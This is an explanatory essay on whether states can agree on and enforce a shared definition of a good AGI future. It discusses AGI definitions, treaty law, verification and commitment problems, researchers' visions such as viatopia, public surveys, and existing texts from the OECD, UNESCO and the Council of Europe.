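# Can International Governance Agree on What a Good AGI Future Is, and Enforce It?

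## What a shared definition of a good AGI future would be, and what enforcing it would take

International governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is states' use of treaties, declarations and shared institutions to steer the development of AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans across all domains. Many people who work on these systems expect them to bring great wealth and medical progress, but many also fear that they could give one country control over all the others or escape human control. Because these effects would cross borders, some researchers want governments to agree in advance on what a good outcome would be. Such an agreement can fail if states cannot define the outcome they want, or if they stop complying when the agreement goes against their interests.

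Even the term "AGI" has no agreed definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the standard at the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is much stricter than matching people at most intellectual work. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), lists four incompatible definitions. OpenAI's is based on economic value, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic's on how far AI speeds up research, and the researcher François Chollet's on how efficiently a system learns. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once included a clause that would take effect when AGI arrived, but the companies have since replaced that trigger with a fixed term. If two companies found a date easier to agree on than the meaning of AGI, states drafting a treaty around "the arrival of AGI" should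 expect at least as much difficulty.

The US government has complicated the terminology by replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in an order of 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In December some agencies were still writing "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Elsewhere the term still usually meant a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas an American negotiator may use it for something as ordinary as a spam filter.

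How close AGI is also depends on how it is defined. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI was here. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% when a software adapter preserved its reasoning between steps. 吴 (2026) reported in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that the model also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which comes closer to ordinary office work.

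### Harms, goals and procedures

Governments could define a good AGI future by listing harms to avoid, listing goals to reach, or agreeing on who will decide later and how.

A definition by harms is an agreed list of outcomes to avoid, such as human extinction or loss of control. It often takes the form of red lines, which are things that no developer may let an AI system do. According to *Global Governance of AI*, by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, top scientists from the United States and China agree that red lines should cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Governments that disagree about religion, markets or elections can still agree that they don't want to lose control of AI. But such a list leaves all other outcomes open, so most people could still be poor or live under a dictator even if every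 red line were respected.

Governments that sign the same list can still disagree about the reasons for it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how an agreement to cap AI development would end, and observes that governments might want the same cap because they fear extinction, engineered pandemics, a failure of military deterrence or unemployment. These differences matter mainly when somebody proposes lifting the cap because the danger has passed, since each government has a different danger in mind.

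A definition by goals describes outcomes to bring about, such as widely shared wealth. The largest working example is the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that include ending poverty, achieving gender equality and tackling climate change. All 193 member states of the United Nations adopted them in 2015 (United Nations in India, *‘Shared blueprint for peace’*, 2026). The goals are not legally binding. The United Nations expects governments to "take ownership" of them and review their own progress, and there is no penalty for missing one.

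The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* rates 36% of the 139 targets with trend data as on track or making moderate progress, 49% as moving too slowly and 15% as below their 2015 level. Nearly a billion people have gained access to safely managed drinking water since 2015, though the figures cannot show how much of that is due to the goals. Official development aid, which the poorest countries depend on, fell by a record 23% in 2025.

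That year also showed how easily a government can abandon the goals without breaking a treaty. Barack Obama had committed the United States to them, but in March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it "rejects and denounces" them, as Global News reported in *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change*. It did so when the General Assembly voted on a resolution for an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, which the American delegate opposed as "soft global governance". The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting*. The American delegation to the Assembly's disarmament committee later disowned wording in at least 16 draft resolutions, in its *Explanation of vote*, because the wording touched on the goals, gender or a UN agreement called the Pact for the Future.

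Still, the goals have had some influence. Lafortune and Sachs, of the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, report that 190 of the 193 member states have presented a voluntary review of their own progress. The United States is among the three that have not. Agreeing on such broad goals probably required leaving out penalties. The development magazine D+C called it an illusion to hope that all countries might have concluded a legally binding agreement of similar scope. If the same holds for AGI, states will be less willing to accept enforcement the more fully they describe a good future.

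A definition by procedure is an agreement on who will decide what is good, and when and how they will decide it. Finke recommends one for a narrow question. States would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI and would also found a new organisation. After a fixed period, that organisation would specify the conditions for letting development go further. States would not need to know today what safe development will look like, but they would have to trust people who have not yet reached a conclusion. Finke sees this difficulty in a related design, a council of experts that would judge the risk. The council might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed it, or be more cautious than they are. Governments that foresee this become less likely to sign.

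### How a state binds itself

Soft law is lawyers' term for international texts, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, that state commitments without legal force. Most of what governments have declared about AI so far is soft law. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Treaty Series, 1980) sets out the basic rules for treaties. Governments negotiated it in 1968 and 1969, and it entered into force in 1980.

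Treaty law is based on consent, so a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state that has not agreed to them. If 190 states signed a treaty halting AGI development, the other three UN members could lawfully continue it, at least until the halt became customary international law.

States often consent to a treaty in two steps. A representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, formally accepting its obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a signature alone does not bind the state to it. The signature does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed to finish an enormous training run before ratifying would probably breach that duty. A state can end the duty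 by making clear that it no longer intends to join.

A state may accept a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state alone. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. It also requires every party to accept a reservation when a small number of states negotiated the treaty and each one's consent depends on all of them applying the whole text. This stricter rule would probably apply to a deal among a handful of AI powers.

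Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and may not use domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. They can usually leave, however, and many treaties include a withdrawal clause. Without one, a party can leave if all the others consent. Otherwise it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and then give twelve months' notice. For an AI agreement, Finke suggests a clause requiring four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A party could then withdraw before an outsider that had started building caught up, but the remaining parties would have only four months' warning.

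### Compliance without a higher authority

Inside a country, a person who breaks a contract may have to answer to a court, and the police can help enforce its ruling. States have no such authority above them. International law treats them as sovereign equals, and international courts can generally judge only states that have accepted their jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions, as can Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

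When one state breaks a treaty, the Vienna Convention lets an injured state do little more than stop complying itself. After a serious breach of a two-party treaty, the other party may suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, the others may do the same if they all agree, and a state especially affected by the breach may, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. So if one party to an agreement not to build AGI cheats, the legal remedy is that the others may start building it too.

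Enforcement is whatever makes a party comply when it would rather not. There is no global police force, so states usually rely on verification, sanctions, loss of benefits and retaliation.

Verification is how parties check that others are complying. Without it, they may not know that there is a violation to punish. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which rival countries limit the size of new training runs, which allows more time for safety research, and each needs a way to check that the other is complying. Sanctions are penalties that other states impose, such as trade bans.

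Loss of benefits works when an agreement gives its members something the others can take away. The Future of Life Institute expects many countries behind the frontier to ask for a share of AI's benefits as a condition of joining, and a government that receives a share has a reason not to cheat. Retaliation means responding to a violation in kind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an AI agreement that would depend on it. States would build verification features into their AI chips and use them to show one another that they were following common rules. A state that stopped could expect the others to stop too, which would leave everyone in more danger. This threat deters a government only if it fears that danger more than it wants to lead in AI.

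Any of this may have little influence on a great power. Some researchers propose that signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Without such a system, Finke expects states to face little material pressure and to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. The Future of Life Institute surveyed existing AI governance initiatives and found none that covered compliance.

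### Leverage and the commitment problem

Leverage is a party's power to improve its terms, and it depends on how well that party and the others would fare without a deal. An employee with a second job offer has leverage when asking for a raise because they could take the other job. They lose that leverage when the offer expires, even though they work as well as before.

For a state, the second offer may be a technological lead. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Finke reasons that with a wider lead, a leading state that cared mainly about reducing risk could insist on conditions that track the real danger more closely, even if they were harder to verify. Under the law of treaties, a state may drive a hard bargain from a seven-month lead, but a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

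A commitment problem arises when two sides want a deal but can't make it because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose a builder will repair a roof only for full payment in advance. Once paid, the builder would gain by moving on to the next customer without doing the repair. The homeowner expects this and refuses, so the roof leaks and the builder has no work. Courts and payment by instalments solve this problem for most homeowners. States can also make their concessions in instalments, but they have no comparable court to enforce the deal.

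AGI could make this problem unusually severe because the later gain might be so large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the idea that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A promise not to abuse that lead would have to hold even after the actor who made it became too strong to punish. They warn that if a rival cannot credibly make such a promise, a government has an incentive to go to war before the rival gets AGI. The same worry motivates a proposal that the United States and China agree to share power before either has AGI.

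The commitment problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to present the case for racing to AGI before arguing against it. If neither of two countries races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each country gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt these payoffs because they think a race endangers the winner too and may not bring it complete domination. Even if the payoffs are right, good verification helps, since each country can stop cooperating as soon as the other does. Verification helps less with a commitment problem, because the weaker party may have nothing left to withhold by the time the stronger one breaks its word.

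Any attempt by states, past or proposed, to settle the future of a powerful technology raises three questions: what the parties define, who has leverage and when, and what makes the parties comply.

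## Attempts by researchers and the public to describe a good future with AGI

Before a treaty can list goals, someone has to find ones that rival governments would agree to. Researchers began looking for such goals well before AGI seemed close. One of the larger attempts took place at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings.

### The World Economic Forum's six visions

Two members of the Forum's Global AI Council, Stuart Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée, started the exercise in April 2020. More than 150 people joined its online workshops and interviews, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons and the science-fiction writers Ken Liu and Madeline Ashby. Their task was to imagine a good future in which AI does most of what people now call work. In a survey from that period, the median computer scientist gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform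 people at essentially every task within 45 years.

Russell and Susskind (2021) summarised six visions in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, without claiming that any of them was clearly achievable or desirable. In one, the world economy is ten times larger and a global tax regime helps to spread the gains. In another, large companies develop AI for the public benefit without holding too much power. In three others, people stay in work: they retrain for new professions, society taxes automation to protect the demand for labour, or machines take the dull and dangerous tasks and leave people with better jobs. In the last, a universal basic income covers everyone's needs and people spend their time on unpaid activities they find worthwhile.

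Each vision has an obvious obstacle. *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022) notes that a few billionaires might end up owning all the significant assets, and that the workers most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take new ones.

The participants disagreed about whether people should go on working. One camp welcomed the end of traditional jobs and usually supported a basic income. The other considered a basic income an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. This camp expected people to earn a living from services that others prefer to get from a human, such as therapy, tutoring and coaching. Both camps wanted a fair distribution of the gains and a very different education system. But a government can't both tax automation to save jobs and speed it up to free people from work, so a treaty that went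 beyond "share the gains fairly" would have to choose between these goals.

Russell and Susskind suggested that people lacked consensus partly because they had hardly discussed what future they wanted. People have discussed it much more since then, and their proposals have become more varied.

### Five kinds of good future

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), an essay on the discussion site EA Forum, sorts these proposals into five overlapping groups, which its author thinks people can combine.

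Some writers expect abundance to make countries cooperate. If AI made the world many times richer, whatever a country could seize in a war would be small compared with what it already had, and fighting would put all of that at risk. AI agents could also negotiate for people, which would allow many deals that are now too much trouble to arrange. The argument depends above all on power staying spread out until such tools exist, since an actor with a decisive strategic advantage has little need to cooperate. It also assumes that people care more about how much they have than about having more than others, which is doubtful for great powers, since neither the United States nor China would gain on the other if both economies grew tenfold.

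Liberal pluralists want a world in which no person, group or AI can impose its idea of a good life on everyone else. Their main safeguard is the right to leave, since people who have somewhere else to go can't be trapped in a utopia. This safeguard depends on people still being able to leave when whoever wants to keep them has far more capable AI. Guaranteeing that would require a strong authority that nobody could leave. The authority would also have to judge when it was protecting individuals and when it was overriding a community, for example over religious education. Many governments would refuse to let an outside body decide that.

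Supporters of waypoint futures think that people know too little about what is good to make permanent decisions, so the priority is to keep options open and continue thinking. They assume that what people learn by waiting will be worth the delay, and that the world can be made safe in the meantime without settling its future. The second assumption may be false, because reducing the risk of catastrophe to almost nothing could require irreversible decisions about global government or space settlement, which supporters wanted to postpone.

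A bleaker idea is a bargain in which people accept a limited share of the universe and humanity's AI successors leave them to flourish there. This works only if humanity has some leverage, which might come from threatening not to release a system or from an AI's desire for a reputation for keeping its word. People would also need a reason to believe the AI's promise. If they understood its mind well enough to verify the promise, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values instead.

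Finally, AI might work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which one powerful system looks for wishes that humanity would share on reflection and acts only where it finds strong agreement. In other versions, each person has an AI agent that extrapolates their preferences and bargains with other people's agents. All of these versions assume that AI can extrapolate preferences without distorting them, which would be hard to check because the wiser people whose wishes the AI reports don't exist. Somebody must also decide whether to count only living humans or to include animals and digital minds, and states building such an AI together would face the same choice.

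Of these five, only the bargain with AI clearly describes an end state. The others mostly describe conditions or processes that might lead to good results. So even writers who set out to say what a good future is have tended to define it by procedure. They have also said little about how to get there from the present, although the period when AI is advancing and it is unsettled who will hold power may be the most dangerous.

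The essay says that the visions come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, rationalist writing and analytic philosophy, and lists religious and non-Western thought as work still to do. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for treaty language, because diplomats from China, India or Saudi Arabia would find little of their own countries' political thought in these proposals.

### Why disaster seems easier to agree on

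The essay observes that people seem to agree more readily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Nearly all value systems condemn extinction and mass suffering, but a description of flourishing has to choose among many more possibilities, which people rank differently.

This favours a definition by harms, but people don't fully agree about harms either. Some, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, have seen the replacement of humanity by AI successors as something like one generation handing over to the next. The essay leaves such views out because people disagree so much about whether they are positive visions at all. People who condemn the same disasters also fear them to different degrees, which is a more practical difficulty. For example, a treaty that allowed only a few licensed developers to build advanced AI would reassure someone who mainly fears terrorists with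 powerful AI and may accept more concentrated power to stop them. The same treaty would alarm someone who mainly fears dictatorship and wants power to stay dispersed.

The heads of the leading AI companies usually describe success as cured diseases, plentiful energy, better education and less work. Hardly anyone opposes these goals, so governments could easily agree to them. Governments would still have to decide who should control the AI that produced these benefits. More wealth also can't settle a contest for status, since two countries can't both be the most powerful.

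### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes agreeing on an intermediate stage instead of a final goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a stage at which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. He compares a society at this stage to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open.

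MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim at it, and later generations have usually found the result repellent. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much about this second approach, but he thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, a government couldn't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

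MacAskill bases his account of what a viatopia would contain on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalents for a whole society include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values and letting better arguments gain acceptance over time.

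Governments would probably find the societal primary goods easy to accept in principle, since they resemble what states already promise one another. The conditions for steering are harder to accept. A government that censors its critics could sign a commitment to let better arguments win only if it expected no one to enforce it. MacAskill calls his list provisional and leaves the details for later essays, so states could not yet negotiate over it.

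### Convergence and compromise

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) concludes that disagreement about values is unlikely to fade as people become better informed. It builds on an earlier argument that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. If so, to reach such a future, people would have to agree very precisely on what is good and be motivated to bring it about.

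They think today's agreement looks broader than it is because people agree mostly on things that are useful for many purposes. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure malaria. Once technology can deliver almost anything, the first may want a life of undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left to satisfy, and the second may find that life nearly worthless. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

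The spread of liberal values over the past two centuries doesn't reassure them much either, because it might be an accident of who industrialised first and who won the wars. They also cite research by Jackson and Medvedev (2024), which they have not vetted, that found that views in Western countries and the rest of the world diverged over 40 years on issues such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia.

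People may not converge on one view of a good future, even with superintelligent advisers to correct their factual errors and bad reasoning. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and people may treat AI advisers the same way. The existence of moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence either, because those truths may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are no moral truths, there is no reason for people with different starting points to reach the same view.

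Wealth would not necessarily make people generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose that most people want a recognisable, comfortable human civilisation and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that has plenty of both.

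Trade works badly when both sides want the same resource and always want more of it. Two groups that each want every galaxy for worshipping a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also requires enforceable agreements. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, but governments negotiating before then would not have them.

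The greater danger is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out such threats in the worst possible way. If harms and benefits count equally, the future would lose 2% of its value, half from the benefits those resources could have produced and half from the harms they caused instead. If harms count 100 times as much, the 100 units of harm outweigh the remaining 99 units of benefit, and the future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, but they doubt that a legal system could easily ban them.

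Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument gives states three reasons to negotiate early. First, people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection. They compare this to a veil of ignorance, where the parties do not yet know who will end up strong or weak. Under it, people may accept a fair process that they would reject once they knew it went against them. Second, people will accept less before they become rich. Someone who wants a comfortable life first, and only then as many galaxies as possible, will settle for much less today than after the comfortable life is secure. Third, a deal among many parties represents more views than a deal among the few who remain after power has become concentrated.

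### Who would choose, and would markets do better?

One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we" in MacAskill's proposal. The reader argued that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another reader found it worrying that most visions of the future came from the chief executives of the top AI companies.

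Governments did agree to adopt the Sustainable Development Goals, so the objection about "we" goes too far if it means that humanity can't agree on anything. But no body had the power to choose between those goals when they conflicted. MacAskill describes what a society needs to choose well but doesn't say who would have the authority to choose. Without an answer, two governments could both endorse viatopia and each conclude that it should lead the way there.

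In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that anyone needs a new vision. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to handle even the far future, including superintelligence and space settlement. In their view, prices reveal information that people can't put into words, and elections let voters correct mistakes and redistribute wealth. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrialisation and predicted a crisis, but didn't foresee that the institutions he expected to collapse would produce the welfare state.

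Goldstein and Salib criticise viatopia for a threshold in its formal definition, under which a society qualifies only if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could attempt a coup with a 20% chance of bringing about a society worth 50% of the maximum, while ordinary liberal democracy would reach 45% for certain. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it is the only route to a viatopia. They say they are not certain which option MacAskill's view recommends. MacAskill could reply that he wants to maximise expected value and that the threshold is only a label, which would answer this example.

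Their objection to the "long reflection" is harder to answer. The long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed as one possible form of viatopia, is a long and stable period in which people work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to think for 200 years before allowing a change that large would have to prevent the growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. An international agreement to do this would have to restrain every country for generations.

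Relying on markets also creates problems between states. The economic theorem that Goldstein and Salib rely on shows that an ideal market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This can be true even if the outcome is wonderful for one country and miserable for the rest. Goldstein and Salib accept that governments must tax and redistribute to prevent this within a country, where the poor can vote. But countries don't share an electorate, so a farmer in Malawi can't vote to tax an American AI company. China is also unlikely to sign a treaty that defines the good future as liberal democracy.

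Goldstein and Salib cast doubt on one of the main reasons for hurrying to agree. Many writers fear lock-in, a decision about the long-term future that becomes practically impossible to reverse. The standard argument for this fear assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and Goldstein and Salib point out that none has ever existed. They see no obvious path from AGI to such an institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. This is more reassuring about what happens inside those democracies than about a race between countries, where each may fear that the other will become dominant.

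### What the public hopes for and fears

Most of these proposals come from a few dozen specialists. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic sought views from a wider group by inviting users of its Claude models to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help managing daily life (13.5%). Only 9.4% mainly hoped that AI would solve problems such as poverty, disease or climate change.

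The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (26.7%), that it will damage jobs and the economy (22.3%) and that people will lose their autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk, which includes human extinction and uncontrollable AI, came up in 6.7% of interviews. Weak laws and oversight worried 14.7%, while 11.7% complained that AI was already too restricted.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that people's hopes for AI came from a few basic desires, such as more time and more autonomy, while their concerns were more varied. This seems to contradict the idea that people agree more easily on what would be disastrous than on what would be good. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because the researchers recorded only one main hope per person but any number of concerns, with an average of 2.3. They also asked what AI would do "for you" if the respondent could wave a magic wand, which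 is a question about personal benefits. Two people who both wish for more free time can still disagree completely about who should control superintelligence.

Regional differences were moderate. In North America, 18% of respondents worried about governance, compared with 12% in East Asia, where respondents worried more than average about losing the ability to think for themselves. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, about twice the share in Western Europe. Respondents there and in several other poorer regions were especially likely to see AI as a way to start a business without much capital. Everyone in the sample already used Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in mainland China, so the study provides very little evidence about public opinion in China, one of the two countries that matter most for a treaty.

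Surveys that reach beyond one company's customers also show mixed feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Governments in the more optimistic regions may therefore find it harder to justify strict limits on AI to their voters, especially if those voters expect AI to make them richer.

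### Whether people should stay in charge

Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of whether humans should keep making the important decisions once AI could make them better. People who want AI to extrapolate humanity's preferences might welcome handing those decisions to a system they trusted. But Yudkowsky's proposal for such a system includes a "Last Judge" who could veto the result, so the handover would not be complete at first.

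Others believe that making one's own decisions is part of a good life, so even rule by a benevolent AI would be a loss. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes their alternative, which includes AI tutors and other tools that help people think but excludes autonomous agents that act in their place.

Goldstein and Salib consider a superintelligence that carries out the long reflection on humanity's behalf, perhaps within an hour, and reaches conclusions that most people reject. A government could force everyone to obey those conclusions, which Goldstein and Salib call illiberal. Alternatively, the AI could argue for them in public without any special power, but it might then persuade few people and change little.

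"Loss of control" is one of the harms that governments find easiest to condemn, but in a treaty they would have to say whether it includes control that people give up voluntarily. For example, a cabinet that followed an AI's advice on every decision would keep its legal powers, so the parties to the treaty could disagree about whether it had lost control.

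## What governments have agreed about AI so far

Governments have been adopting joint texts about AI since 2019. Most cover how people should build and use AI systems, with much less on the kind of world AI should lead to. None settles whether anyone should build AGI or who should control it.

### From the OECD to the Council of Europe

The first text governments agreed on was the 2019 Recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. All 38 members and eight other countries have accepted it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). The Recommendation is soft law, so governments promise only their best efforts. Under its principles, good AI contributes to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, respects human rights and democratic values,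 and is transparent, safe and accountable. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm.

China is not a member of the OECD, but it belongs to the G20, whose ministers endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019. The Chinese government therefore accepted a text under which AI should respect "human rights and democratic values". It risked little by doing so, because the G20 principles, like the OECD's, are not binding.

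UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a broader Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Its idea of a good outcome includes human dignity, gender equality, a healthy environment and peaceful societies. It also contains definite prohibitions. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should generally not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. All 193 member states accepted this voluntary text, including China, whose police use AI to watch the public on a vast scale. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as a consensus among all recognised countries, but the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

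Governments came closest to discussing AGI in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley, England. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul, countries promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, 2024). Such thresholds would provide a measurable standard for a definition based on harms.

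In March 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The resolution is non-binding and covers only non-military AI. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. In September UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the compact, which is also non-binding, they agreed to close digital divides, protect human rights online and govern AI "for the benefit of humanity". They did not define that benefit, but they promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

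The one treaty on the list comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, parties must ensure that people can challenge decisions an AI system made about them and that they know when they are dealing with a machine. National authorities must also be able to ban some uses.

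The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories. They were the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. Under the Council of Europe's rules, the treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from the Council's member states. The European Union is not a member state, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

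Even once in force, the treaty would do little about AGI. It does not cover national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained an AGI and kept it inside its own data centre might therefore fall outside the treaty, although some researchers fear that people could lose control at that stage. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". A conference of government officials will review how well the parties meet their obligations, but it can only make findings and recommendations.

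The European Union will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act of 2024, which is much stronger. The Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones whose systems affect people in the EU, because the member states have given EU institutions the power to make such laws. No global body has that power. Even so, the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

### The same words for different values

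Governments may not agree on what good AI is, even though these texts share much of their vocabulary. To see how far the overlap goes, Golpayegani and colleagues collected 13 documents that EU bodies, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. They looked for each one's criteria for successful AI.

A legal researcher read six of the documents closely and recorded the concepts in each. Of the 75 concepts recorded, 18 appeared in all six. The Council of Europe's treaty had the fewest, with 30, and the EU's AI Act had the most, with 59.

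The team then ran the program BERTopic on all 13 documents. It groups sentences with similar meanings and lists the words typical of each group, and two researchers named the groups. This produced 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 common to both. The team merged these topics with the hand-coded concepts and sorted the resulting 157 concepts into ten themes, which ranged from the technical qualities of a system to the principles by which a whole society should govern AI.

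All the bodies expected that trustworthy AI was achievable and that its benefits would come if protections were in place. But Golpayegani and colleagues concluded that words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" often stood for different commitments, which they call "same terminology, different values". The documents' topics suggest some of these differences. The later EU documents are largely about risk management and legal compliance, while those from outside the EU contain more about sustainable development, international cooperation and peace. The emphasis also changed within the EU. Accountability was a core principle in its expert group's early guidelines but is less prominent in the AI Act and related documents.

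Counting concepts can't establish that the values differ. A count can show that two texts both mention privacy, for example, but not how much policing or profit a government should give up to protect it. The finding that the values differ therefore depends on how the researchers interpreted the texts. It is plausible, and if true it would be a serious problem for a treaty with penalties, because two governments could sign a promise of "human-centric AI" and not discover that they meant different things until one accused the other of breaking it.

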